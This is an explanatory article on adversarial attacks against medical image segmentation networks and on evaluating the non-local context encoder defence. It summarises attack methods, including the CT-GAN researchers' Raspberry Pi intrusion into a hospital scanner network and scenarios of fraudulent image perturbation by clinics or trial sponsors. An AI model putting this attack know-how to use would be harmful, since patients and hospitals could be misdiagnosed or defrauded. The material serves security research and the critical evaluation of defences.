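Software can use a segmentation mask to calculate a tumour's width or volume and compare the result with an earlier scan. A standard measurement on chest radiographs is the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Clinicians usually read a ratio above 0.5 as a sign of an enlarged heart. Drug trials also depend on measurements. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes tumour burden, the amount of tumour in the body, as a common secondary endpoint in cancer trials, often measured on chest scans.

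Masks can also limit which part of an image another program analyses. A nodule detector may search only inside the lung mask, and a skin cancer classifier may receive only the part of the photograph around the lesion. Radiotherapy planning software looks for a plan that delivers the prescribed dose to the outlined tumour and keeps the dose to outlined healthy organs below set limits.

### From a wrong mask to a wrong decision

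Suppose an attacker produces the mask described earlier, which leaves out 5% of the lung area at one corner but still has a Dice score of 0.97. If the lungs cover 18,000 pixels of a 256 × 256 radiograph, the missing corner has 900 pixels, the area of a 30 × 30 square. Pixels in the shrunken JSRT images are about 1.4 mm wide, so the square is about 42 mm across and could easily contain a 20 mm nodule. A detector that searches only inside the mask would not examine that region, and its report would look the same as one for a healthy lung.

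A radiologist who also reads the radiograph could find the nodule, because the attack has barely changed the image. If the software displays the lung outline, the radiologist could probably see the missing corner too. The danger is greater when the software shows only its final result, or when it decides which radiographs a person reads first. Some programs make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. Finlayson and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such image-reading program, for eye disease, in April 2018.

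A wrong lung mask can also distort a measurement. Some software could measure chest width between the outer edges of the two lungs. A heart 150 mm wide in a chest 290 mm wide gives a ratio of 0.52, which suggests enlargement. If the mask extends each lung outwards by five pixels, the chest seems 14 mm wider and the ratio falls to 0.49. A clinician might notice the error by comparing the outline with the ribs, but not from the ratio alone.

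The usual warning signs of melanoma include a diameter above 6 mm, asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour. If the mask of a round skin lesion 6.4 mm across leaves out a rim 0.3 mm wide, the measured diameter is 5.8 mm. This mask has a Dice score of 0.90, close to the average for the best entry at ISBI 2016, so an error of this size is unremarkable. An attacker could also trim the irregular parts of the border, so that a program that measures shape would score the lesion as rounder.

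A dermatologist examining the patient would judge the lesion by eye and probably ignore the faulty mask. The mask matters more in a remote screening service, where a program might use it to calculate a risk score before any doctor sees the photograph.

Clinicians normally review radiotherapy outlines before they approve a plan. They would notice an organ in the wrong place, but a boundary off by a few millimetres is harder to catch. Finlayson and colleagues point out that experts themselves disagree about such boundaries, citing studies of radiotherapy outlines for breast cancer and for organs in the head and neck. If clinicians miss the error, part of the tumour may receive too little radiation or a healthy organ too much.

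### An intruder on the hospital network

Hospitals store and move scans through a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network that connects scanners, a central server and radiologists' workstations. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) tested how easily an intruder could reach the scans. The researchers searched the internet and found 842 exposed PACS servers. They also tried a physical attack on a hospital that had given permission.

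They waited at night until the cleaners opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, between a CT scanner's workstation and the network. The installation took 30 seconds. They could then control the device wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. To test it, they scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which crossed the network in readable form. Within ten minutes, they had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The company that supplied the PACS software, which has over 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals do not encrypt this traffic because it is "not common practice".

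In a separate experiment, Mirsky and colleagues trained generative networks to add lung nodules to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that some were fake. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with nodules removed. These counts come from the paper's results table, which does not support the higher success rate for removal, 95.8%, given in the text. In a second trial, the radiologists knew about the tampering, but it still succeeded for at least 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones.

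This experiment altered the visible content of the scans to change a diagnosis, and did not target masks. Still, it gives us less reason to expect faint perturbations from such an intruder. A faint perturbation deceives only the software, but someone who can rewrite a scan can deceive the radiologist as well. *Jekyll* (2021), which describes another attack using generative models, argues for visible changes for this reason. A faint perturbation makes more sense if no person reads the scan, or if the attacker expects someone to inspect it later.

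The intruder also has less information than the attackers in most experiments. Access to the network gives the intruder the images but not the segmentation model's weights. On chest radiographs, Bortsova and colleagues found that attackers without the weights could degrade a mask but could not impose a chosen shape. Such an intruder would find it easier to produce obviously bad masks, which staff may well notice, than plausible false ones.

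That protection disappears if the hospital uses a model whose weights are public. The cancer detector in the *CT-GAN* experiment was such a model. It won a million-dollar competition in 2017, and its developers released both the code and the trained model. Anyone can run a white-box attack on a copy of such a model, but they still need a way to alter the hospital's images.

Digital signatures would make tampering on the network much easier to detect. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already has a place for them. If the scanner signed each image, the viewing software could detect any later change, including an added tumour that a robust segmentation network would simply outline. Some software suppliers offered this feature, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS use it.

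### Clinics, trial sponsors, insurers and suppliers

Finlayson and colleagues are more concerned with people who handle the images legitimately and have money at stake. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and they cite an estimate of up to $272 billion in medical fraud in 2011. They expected insurers and regulators to rely increasingly on algorithms to confirm diagnoses and judge drugs, which would create a reason to manipulate the inputs.

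In one scenario, an insurer pays for skin surgery only if a network classifies the surgery as necessary from a photograph. A dishonest dermatologist adds a perturbation to borderline photographs so that the network always classifies surgery as necessary. In another, an insurer perturbs mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for eye surgery.

The scenario closest to segmentation is a drug trial whose sponsor perturbs chest scans to lower the measured tumour burden. If a network outlined the tumours, the masks in the treated group would only need to be slightly smaller, so no single mask would have to look strange. The scans would still look normal if the sponsor later made them public.

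A fraudulent clinic might choose a faint perturbation over a cruder trick, such as submitting a photograph of someone else's melanoma, because an insurer could detect the substitution. Retinal images, radiographs and skin photographs can identify a person almost as reliably as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and with images from other claims. A perturbed image would pass both checks because it shows the right patient.

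Finlayson and colleagues supported the scenarios by attacking classifiers of retinal images, chest radiographs and skin lesions. When the attacker had access to the weights, PGD reduced accuracy to zero on all three. Transfer attacks from a network with the same architecture cut accuracy to 15.1% on chest radiographs and 37.9% on skin images. These attacks needed to change one label per image, which is much easier than imposing a particular mask. The attacker would also have to guess the architecture, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that this is realistic because most medical classifiers are adapted from a few standard networks.

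A clinic may also learn from the results it gets back, as in Dietrich and McShannon's attack on thyroid scans. An insurer could limit or monitor repeated submissions, which would make this attack harder to run through a billing system than on a copy of the software.

Experiments usually assume a white-box attacker, meaning one who has the network's weights. The network's supplier has them but has little need for adversarial images, because it could alter the network itself. A company that stores or enhances scans before they reach the network would have more use for such images, perhaps to make a competitor's product look unreliable. It would still need a copy of the competitor's network to carry out a white-box attack.

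None of this work documents a real attack. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans of a dummy with the hospital's permission, and Finlayson and colleagues present their cases as hypothetical. Ordinary cybercrime against hospitals is a more established problem. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) reports that health care is still a favourite target of cyber criminals.

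### Is brittleness a problem without an attacker?

Adversarial tests may be useful even if nobody attacks a hospital's network. If a change of two or three grey levels can destroy a lung mask, the network must be relying on something other than the features a radiologist would use. An average score on 123 similar radiographs would not reveal this. Such a network might also fail on an unusual patient or a poor image, and an adversarial test gives some warning of that.

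The objection is that patients encounter new scanners and ordinary noise far more often than worst-case perturbations, and a network that resists one kind of disturbance may not resist the other. The brain scan results from Paschali and colleagues support this, since SegNet scored slightly higher than U-Net under attack but much lower under random noise. A hospital that chose between them by the attack results alone would have picked SegNet, which noise damaged more.

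A change of scanner can also fall outside the perturbation budget. If a new machine makes every image 10% brighter, a pixel at 200 moves to 220. A guarantee that the network withstands changes of up to 8 grey levels would not cover this change of 20. The network may still segment the images well, since a smooth change in brightness is much less harmful than a perturbation computed to cause errors. The only way to find out is to test it on images from the new scanner.

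Finlayson and colleagues note that several methods for improving robustness reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and regard this as an ethical problem in medicine. The lower accuracy would affect every patient, but the defence would help only if someone attacked. For a hospital whose radiologists check the masks, testing for scanner changes and noise is probably more urgent. Adversarial tests matter more where payments or trial results depend on a network's output and no independent person checks it.

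### The law in late 2026

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the EU AI Act's security requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err), poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. Another paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their environment, which is closer to the problem of noise and changing scanners.

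Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but specifies no perturbation budget or minimum Dice score. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Its reference to unauthorised third parties fits the hospital intruder better than the dermatologist who submits altered images through an authorised account. The later clause on adversarial examples does not specify an attacker, so it may cover both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) also identifies shortcomings in these provisions and calls for closer links between the legal terms and machine learning research.

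These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Annex I covers medical devices, according to the June 2026 text of the same law, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The duties will therefore apply to segmentation software that counts as a high-risk medical device from August 2028.

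Some devices may face weaker duties even then. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and requires it to specify those cases by August 2027. A manufacturer that puts a model on the market before the deadline can also keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device rules the primary framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

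The US FDA issued its current guidance on device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), on 3 February to replace a version from June 2025. It recommends how manufacturers should design and label devices and what security documents they should submit before a device goes on sale. The guidance is not binding, but it covers legal requirements for "cyber devices" under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as 24x7 Magazine (2026) reports.

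The FDA's broader guidance for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026, labelled "Not for implementation". The FDA's narrower guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. It covers plans in which a manufacturer describes changes to an AI device in advance. These changes could include retraining a segmentation network.

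## How does the non-local context encoder work, and what did its authors measure?

The non-local context encoder (NLCE) is a block of layers that can be added to an existing segmentation network. He et al. developed it because they considered adversarial training too limited, since the attacked images it uses come from particular networks and attack methods.

Their block combines two components from earlier work on everyday images and video. The first, a non-local operation, mixes features from across the image. The second, a learned codebook, then summarises the whole image and adjusts the strength of each feature channel. He and colleagues built a complete network, the non-local context encoding network (NLCEN), around the block and reported that it was the most robust of the six networks they attacked.

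### Why context might help

A pixel inside a lung resembles many other lung pixels. According to He and colleagues, if the network bases its prediction at that pixel on all the pixels related to it, fusing them gradually weakens the noise at any one of them. An earlier filter for cleaning up grainy photographs, called non-local means, uses a similar idea. It replaces each pixel with a weighted mean of all the pixels, giving more weight to those whose surroundings look similar. Wang, Girshick and colleagues modelled the non-local operation on this filter in *Non-local Neural Networks* (2017).

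Averaging cancels random noise, but an attacker can align the errors. If all the related pixels shift by the same amount in the same direction, so does their mean. Averaging therefore helps most when the perturbation affects only some of the related pixels or pushes them in different directions.

He and colleagues also expect context to make the perturbation larger. When an attacker demands a wrong label at one pixel, backpropagation carries the error to every related pixel, so the perturbation spreads and the attacked image looks noticeably different from the original. This would hinder an attacker who had to keep the perturbation's L2 norm small or alter only a few pixels. It is less of an obstacle in their experiments, where the budget lets the attack alter every pixel.

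Their other reason is that human anatomy is fairly stable, so an attacker who wants to erase the left lung would have to disturb the right lung as well.

A per-pixel budget lets the attacker disturb both lungs at full strength, so the extra work matters only if the two goals conflict. They might conflict if the attacker wanted to erase only the left lung, because changes to the right lung would have to make the left one disappear without affecting the right. He and colleagues attacked with the inverted mask, which erases both lungs at once, so making the right lung look less like lung serves both goals. The anatomical argument therefore fits an attack on one lung better than the attack they ran.

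### The non-local operation, step by step

The block receives a feature map with H rows, W columns and C channels. It treats this as N = H × W separate features, x₁ to x_N, each of which is a list of C numbers describing one position. For every pair of positions, it computes a weight:

f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ))

Here θ and φ each multiply a feature by a learned matrix. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so it is large when the lists have high values in the same places. The exponential makes every weight positive and exaggerates the differences between dot products. If one dot product exceeds another by 1, its weight is 2.7 times as large.

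The block then takes a weighted average over all positions:

yᵢ = Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) g(xⱼ) / Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The function g is another learned matrix, and the division makes the weights for each position add up to 1. (He and colleagues print the sum in the denominator over i, which appears to be a slip. Wang and colleagues sum over j, and the diagram of the NLCE shows a softmax, the function that performs this normalisation.)

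Finally, the block adds the average to the original feature:

zᵢ = W_z yᵢ + xᵢ

W_z is a learned matrix that maps the average back to C channels. The block then adds the result to its input, and this residual connection makes it easy to insert into a trained network. If W_z starts at zero, the block initially leaves its input unchanged, and training can gradually add the non-local part.

The non-local operation computes its weights from the image, without using distance, whereas a convolution uses the same weights for every image. Wang and colleagues point out that this version of the formula is the same as self-attention, a method from machine translation that is now the core of transformers.

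Stacked convolutions can also connect distant positions, but only through many layers, which Wang and colleagues describe as inefficient and hard to train. They developed their operation mainly to classify videos and also tested it on object detection, where it improved accuracy. Its use against adversarial attacks came from He and colleagues.

### A worked example with three features

Suppose the feature map has only three positions and two channels. Position 1 is in the left lung, position 2 is in the right lung and position 3 is outside both. Their features are x₁ = (2, 0), x₂ = (2, 0) and x₃ = (0, 2), so the first channel indicates lung and the second indicates background. To keep the arithmetic simple, let θ, φ, g and W_z leave their inputs unchanged.

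For position 1, the dot products with the three features are 4, 4 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 54.6 and 1, which add up to 110.2. Dividing each by this total gives weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. Position 1 therefore gives equal weight to itself and the opposite lung, and almost none to the background.

Now suppose an attack lowers the lung channel at position 1 from 2 to 1.2, or does the same at both lung positions:

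| Case | Weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 | Average y₁ | Output z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | (1.98, 0.02) | (3.98, 0.02) |
| Attack on position 1 | 0.260, 0.679, 0.062 | (1.67, 0.12) | (2.87, 0.12) |
| Attack on positions 1 and 2 | 0.447, 0.447, 0.106 | (1.07, 0.21) | (2.27, 0.21) |

The attack cuts the lung signal at position 1 by 40%. If the right lung is intact, the output signal falls by only 28%, partly because the average at position 1 now gives more weight to position 2. If the attack reaches both lungs, the output signal falls by 43%, so averaging no longer protects it.

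The residual addition also limits the benefit. It passes on the full disturbance at position 1, and the weighted average adds a little more, so the output falls by 1.11 when the feature falls by 0.8. The output's percentage drop is smaller because its starting value is larger. Whether this makes a real network harder to fool depends on its learned weights, including those in later layers.

### The codebook and the scaling of channels

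Zhang, Dana and colleagues (2018) introduced the second half of the block in *Context Encoding for Semantic Segmentation*. They wanted networks to use the type of scene when labelling its parts. Their example is a person labelling a photograph from a list of 150 categories. If the person first notes that the photograph shows a bedroom, the list of likely labels becomes much shorter.

The codebook contains K codewords, d₁ to d_K, which the network learns during training. Each one represents a typical feature. The block first converts every zᵢ into a list z′ᵢ of the same length as a codeword, then subtracts each codeword from it to get the residual rᵢₖ = z′ᵢ − dₖ. It weights each residual by how close the feature is to that codeword:

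eᵢₖ = rᵢₖ · exp(−sₖ‖rᵢₖ‖²) / Σₗ exp(−sₗ‖rᵢₗ‖²)

This is called soft assignment because each feature is shared among the codewords. The learned smoothing factor sₖ controls how sharply a codeword's share falls with distance. For example, if a feature is the single number 0.9, the codewords are 0 and 1, and both smoothing factors are 5, the first codeword's share is 1.8% and the second's is 98.2%. The feature then adds 0.018 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.016 to the first codeword's total and 0.982 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.098 to the second's.

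The block adds these contributions over all positions to get one total per codeword, eₖ = Σᵢ eᵢₖ. It then rescales each total with batch normalisation, sets negative values to zero and adds the results together. This gives a single list of numbers, e, that describes the whole image. A last learned matrix turns e into one scaling factor per channel:

γ = sigmoid(W_γ e)

The sigmoid function turns each value into a factor between 0 and 1. The block then multiplies every position in a channel of the feature map by that channel's factor, so a factor of 0.9 leaves the channel almost unchanged and a factor of 0.2 removes most of its strength.

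On everyday scenes with 59 categories, the codebook raised a ResNet-50 network's mean Jaccard index from 41.0% to 47.6%, with about 3–5% more computation. Zhang and colleagues raised it to 49.2% by also training the network to predict which categories each image contained. The loss that He and colleagues describe has no term for this prediction task, which would teach a lung network very little because every radiograph contains both lung and background.

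The bedroom example has no close counterpart in lung segmentation, because there are only two labels and knowing that the image is a chest radiograph doesn't rule out either. If the codebook makes the lung masks more robust, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by scaling down channels that the perturbation has amplified across the image.

Neither half of the block represents the position of one lung relative to the other. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, describes the codebook's summary as permutation-invariant, meaning that shuffling the positions would not change it. The non-local weights also depend only on the features' content. Shuffling the positions in a feature map would therefore only shuffle the block's output in the same way.

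Any information about where the lungs lie must therefore come from the convolutional layers around the block. These layers can provide it because a feature from a deep layer depends on much of the image and can reflect its position in the chest. But the NLCE alone is not enough to support the anatomical argument, much of which may depend on what the ordinary layers have already learned.

### Four blocks in a feature pyramid

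The NLCEN starts from a ResNet, a standard convolutional network whose layers form groups at successively lower resolutions. He and colleagues used an 18-layer version for the lungs and a 50-layer version for the larger set of skin images. They placed an NLCE after each of four groups, conv2 to conv5, and named the outputs E₂ to E₅.

In a standard ResNet, a 256 × 256 image gives feature maps of 64 × 64, 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 at these four levels. Comparing every position with every other takes far more computation on the finest map, which has 4,096 positions and nearly 17 million pairs, than on the coarsest, which has 64 positions and 4,096 pairs. Wang and colleagues describe the operation as lightweight on small maps and suggest subsampling the positions to reduce the computation.

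A feature pyramid then carries information from the coarse maps to the fine ones. The coarsest output, P₅, is E₅ after a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately. At each finer level, the network enlarges the previous output and adds it to the map from the NLCE:

Pᵢ = Eᵢ + enlarge(conv(Pᵢ₊₁))

Each of the four outputs, P₂ to P₅, produces its own rough mask in what He and colleagues call the global phase. In the refinement phase, the network combines the four outputs into a final mask with sharper boundaries. P₃, P₄ and P₅ first pass through one, two and three bottleneck blocks respectively, which are short groups of convolutions that temporarily reduce the number of channels. P₂ skips this step. The network then enlarges the results to the same size, stacks them and predicts the final mask from the stack.

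The training loss covers all five masks:

L = ¼(L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + L₅) + 0.25 Lᵣ

L₂ to L₅ are the pixel-wise losses of the rough masks, and Lᵣ is the loss of the final mask. All five have the same weight, so training pushes the network to find the lungs at every resolution. Testing uses only the final mask, and the attack computes its gradient from Lᵣ alone.

### Six networks under the same attack

He and colleagues compared the NLCEN with five published networks, training and attacking each one on both the lung and the skin images:

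| Network | Original purpose | Main way of taking in context |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Biomedical images in general | Repeated pooling |
| InvertedNet | Organs on chest radiographs | Subsampling, delayed to preserve detail |
| CDNN | Skin lesions | Stacked convolutions |
| NWCN | Lungs on chest radiographs | Convolutions with widely spaced sampling points |
| SLSDeep | Skin lesions | Spaced convolutions and pyramid pooling |

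He and colleagues used 124 JSRT radiographs for training and 123 for testing, a split they took from Hwang and Park (2017). *Accurate Lung Segmentation via Network-Wise Training of Convolutional Networks*, which introduced NWCN, divided the radiographs into odd- and even-numbered halves, then swapped the training and test halves and averaged the results. He and colleagues describe only one training set and one test set. For the skin lesions, they enlarged the ISBI 2016 training set with flips and small rotations.

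He and colleagues used the targeted form of iterative FGSM, aimed at the inverse of the true mask. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which they cite for the method, reports that an iterative targeted attack on photographs caused misclassification in more than 99% of cases. They chose an iterative white-box attack because of such high success rates.

The budgets ran from 0.5 to 32 grey levels, and the number of steps at each budget ε was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, rounded up. At a budget of 0.5, this gives a single step, so the attack is the same as one-step FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues chose the rule heuristically, partly to limit computation. Even so, He and colleagues needed about two hours to attack the lung test set at a single budget, as long as it took to train the network. So few steps may not find the most damaging perturbations, and the scores below depend on whether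 they do.

### Lungs barely change, skin lesions do

These are the NLCEN's scores on clean images and at the largest budget, from He and colleagues:

| Images | Dice, clean | Dice, budget 32 | Jaccard, clean | Jaccard, budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (JSRT) | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.929 |
| Skin lesions (ISBI 2016) | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.844 | 0.704 |

The NLCEN's accuracy on lungs drops very little under attack. In Hwang and Park's comparison, a human observer's lung masks have a Jaccard index of 0.946 against the reference masks. The NLCEN matched that score on clean radiographs and fell 0.017 below it under attack. He et al. conclude that the attacks have almost no effect on their lung model.

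On skin images, the attack more than doubles the average shortfall from a perfect Dice score, from 0.093 to 0.199. The scores also vary widely between images. If every attacked image had the average Dice score of 0.801, the Jaccard index would be 0.668, but the reported average is 0.704. The average Jaccard index exceeds the converted value when Dice scores differ between images, and the gap grows with the spread. A rough calculation from the two averages gives a standard deviation in Dice score of about 0.1 on clean skin images and 0.2 under attack. The network therefore still segmented some lesions well under attack, while its masks for others scored far below 0.801.

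He et al. show the other five networks' scores only as curves. They state that the NLCEN was the most accurate of the six at the largest perturbation budget on both datasets. On clean images, they rank it first on the skin dataset and close to first on the lung dataset.

The ranking on clean skin images holds only for the versions of the networks that He and colleagues trained themselves. In *SLSDeep*, Sarker, Rashwan and colleagues (2018) report a Dice score of 0.955 for their own network on ISBI 2016 and 0.912 for CDNN, both above the NLCEN's 0.907. They obtained the SLSDeep score with images of 384 × 384 pixels, the best of the sizes they tried, so shrinking the images to 256 × 256 may have reduced its accuracy. The rivals in this comparison may therefore not have been at their best. This weakens the claim that the NLCEN is both more accurate and more robust, but it doesn't mean the rivals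 were more fragile as a result, since accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to robustness in earlier studies.

### Why skin might be harder to protect

He and colleagues explain the larger drop on skin by saying that skin images contain little context. This is plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways. The skin images are in colour, the skin network has a deeper ResNet, and skin lesions were already harder to segment before the attack. Lungs also tend to be much darker than the surrounding tissue on a radiograph, and this contrast could make them easier to protect whether or not the network uses context. Attacks on chest radiographs by Bortsova and colleagues partly failed where a region's brightness differed too much from that of lung, although they allowed much smaller perturbations.

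He and colleagues report that all five competing methods failed on attacked skin lesions at a budget of 32, while the NLCEN still found the lesions. If these images contain very little context, stable anatomy cannot explain the NLCEN's advantage. Dilution could explain it, because the pixels inside a lesion often resemble each other even when the lesion's shape is unpredictable. Other parts of the NLCEN, such as the feature pyramid or the five training masks, could also be responsible.

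Removing the NLCE from the skin network would help decide between these explanations. If He and colleagues are right about context, the block should make less difference on skin than on lungs. They compared networks with and without the block only on lungs.

### The missing failure

He and colleagues list four of the five rival networks as failing on lungs at a budget of 32, leaving out SLSDeep without comment. SLSDeep probably performed better than the other four, though its masks may still have been clearly worse than the NLCEN's.

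SLSDeep already uses context from the whole image. Its pyramid pooling summarises the feature map at four scales, in grids of 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 cells. The single cell of the 1 × 1 grid covers the entire image. The network enlarges all four summaries to the size of the original feature map and stacks them with it, so the final layers can use them to label every position.

If pyramid pooling is what kept SLSDeep's lung masks usable, this supports the idea that global context protects lung segmentation. It also makes the NLCE less special, because pooling is simpler than comparing every pair of positions and might provide much of the benefit. The 2 × 2 grid also preserves some information about position, which the NLCE does not represent directly.

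SLSDeep's unusual loss might also explain the result. It includes a term that compares the edges in the predicted mask with those in the true mask, so training doesn't treat the pixels as completely independent. Sarker and colleagues added this term to get sharper boundaries, and it raised the Dice score on clean ISBI 2016 images from 0.919 to 0.955. Neither study tested its effect under attack. A direct comparison would replace the NLCE with pyramid pooling in the same network and keep the same loss.

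### Removing half of the block

To find out which part of the NLCE matters, He and colleagues compared several versions of their lung network. They first trained it without any NLCE. Then they froze those layers, so that further training could not change them, and added one of the following:

- the codebook and channel scaling, without the non-local operation
- the non-local operation, without the codebook
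- the complete NLCE

In a last step, they unfroze every layer of the complete network and trained it further.

Each half of the block, used alone, made the network more robust than it was without an NLCE, and using both halves worked better than using either one. The final round of training further improved accuracy and robustness. He and colleagues present the scores as curves, so the size of each gain is hard to state precisely.

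Freezing the layers strengthens this design because all the frozen versions share the same ResNet weights, so differences in how the ResNet was trained cannot explain the results. The added layers must either change how much of the perturbation's effect reaches the mask or make it harder for the attack to find a damaging perturbation.

The design is less convincing as evidence about context itself. By this description, the versions with added layers had more weights than the original network and a second round of training that it did not have. A fair control would add ordinary convolutions of a similar size to the frozen network and train them for just as long. If those gave a smaller gain, that would be much better evidence that information from the whole image helps.

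### Adding the block to other networks

He and colleagues also inserted the NLCE into the five rival networks. They added one block to four of the networks, between the last layer that reduces resolution and the first that increases it. They added two to NWCN because the version they used consists of two networks in sequence. They then trained all five from scratch on the lung images and attacked them again.

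They report that the networks with an NLCE had significantly higher Dice and Jaccard scores than those without, and again show the results as curves. They describe no statistical test, so by "significantly" they probably mean "clearly".

This is the best evidence that the NLCE's benefit does not depend on the rest of the NLCEN. The five networks have different layouts and losses, and none has the NLCEN's complete pyramid or its five training masks. SLSDeep already had pyramid pooling, so if its improvement is real, the NLCE adds something that pooling over fixed regions does not.

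U-Net is also a demanding case because its skip connections bypass a block in the middle of the network, so perturbed features can still reach the final layers. If the NLCE still improved the results, that would mean the decoder relies on the coarse features enough for the NLCE to affect the mask.

Like the previous experiment, the insertion experiment doesn't control for the extra layers in each modified network. It also tests only lung segmentation, where context should help most. He and colleagues suggest that their block can in principle improve any convolutional network for biomedical segmentation, but they directly compared networks with and without it on only 123 radiographs of one kind.

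## Can the reported robustness of the non-local context encoder be trusted?

He et al. trained the NLCEN only on unattacked radiographs, but attacks that changed each pixel by up to 32 grey levels lowered its Dice score on lungs by only 0.008. Bortsova et al. attacked a U-Net variant on radiographs from the same collection, and its predictions lost nearly all overlap with the true masks at 2.6 levels.

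Networks trained to resist attacks don't usually do this well either. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), Croce, Singh and Hein tested a network trained on images attacked with a budget of 4. It labelled 92.7% of pixels correctly in clean everyday photographs, 71.7% under attack at a budget of 8, and 28.1% at 12. Photographs with 21 possible labels are much harder to segment than lungs, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, it would be surprising if one extra block of layers did so much better than the established defence.

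A budget of 32 also lets the attacker erase any edge with a contrast below 64 grey levels. If one side of an edge has a grey level of 100 and the other 160, the attacker can set both to 130 by changing each pixel by 30. Where the border of a lung is faint enough to be erased this way, the network would have to infer it from the rest of the chest.

Either the NLCEN is as robust as reported, or the attack failed to find the perturbations that would have damaged it. Other perturbations within the same budget might lower the Dice score further, so the measured 0.963 is an upper limit on the network's worst-case score at that budget.

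### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients fails if the gradients are uninformative. Suppose a pixel's score stays constant for small changes to the image, then drops sharply and flips the label once the change reaches 5 levels. The gradient at the original image is zero, so it gives PGD no direction to follow. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a network look robust even though damaging perturbations still exist.

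In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference whose developers had claimed they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues worked around the masking, for example by replacing a layer that had no usable gradient with a smooth approximation, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. A network trained this way still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly at an attack budget of about 8 levels.

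They trace the problem to three causes: operations with missing or incorrect gradients, randomness, and very deep computations in which gradients explode or vanish. The NLCE has no obvious source of the first two, since its operations are differentiable and its design includes no deliberate randomness. But the softmax in its non-local operation and the sigmoid that scales its channels can both saturate, meaning that their output stops responding to their input.

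When a softmax divides weight between two positions, the sensitivity of one position's weight w to the gap between their dot products is w(1 − w). This is 0.25 when the dot products are equal. When they differ by 10, the larger weight is 0.99995 and the sensitivity is 0.000045, about 5,500 times smaller. An attacker might do a lot of damage by shifting the weight to different positions, but the gradient would barely show this.

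Saturated weights are unlikely to have disabled the attack completely. The residual connection gives the gradient a path around the weighted average, and the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so shrinking every entry equally would not weaken it. The skin results also suggest that any gradient masking was incomplete, since the same attack clearly damaged a network with the same kind of block. Partial masking remains possible, and He and colleagues do not report how often the weights saturate.

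### The 2019 attack against the standard checks

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a checklist of mistakes that had led researchers to overestimate their defences. The list came out in the same year as the NLCEN paper, so He and colleagues could hardly have followed it, but it is a useful way to judge their test:

| Check | Purpose | Lung test by He and colleagues |
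|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Shows whether the attack has converged | One fixed number per budget, from 1 step at 0.5 to 36 at 32 |
| Restart from random points | Guards against a single run getting stuck | Each run began at the original image |
| Raise the budget until the network fails | Shows that the attack can succeed at all | Stopped at 32, with Dice at 0.963 |
| Use transfer or gradient-free attacks | Avoids the defended network's gradients | None reported |
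| Try several losses and targets | One loss may be a poor guide to the damage | One target, the inverted mask |
| Design an attack for this defence | Aims at the part that provides the protection | None reported |

Athalye and colleagues regard it as a warning sign if a larger budget does not make the attack more successful. The lung results show this sign, since raising the budget from 0.5 to 32 levels made very little difference. But a network that could withstand 32 levels would produce the same flat curve. Testing larger budgets would distinguish a weak attack from a robust network. At 128 levels the attacker can turn the whole radiograph a uniform grey, and the network could then draw an average pair of lungs but not the lungs of that patient. If the Dice score stayed at 0.96, the attack would clearly be missing perturbations that work.

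Passing such checks would not prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test, although some defences that mask gradients do not show them. Carlini and colleagues likewise call their own list neither necessary nor sufficient.

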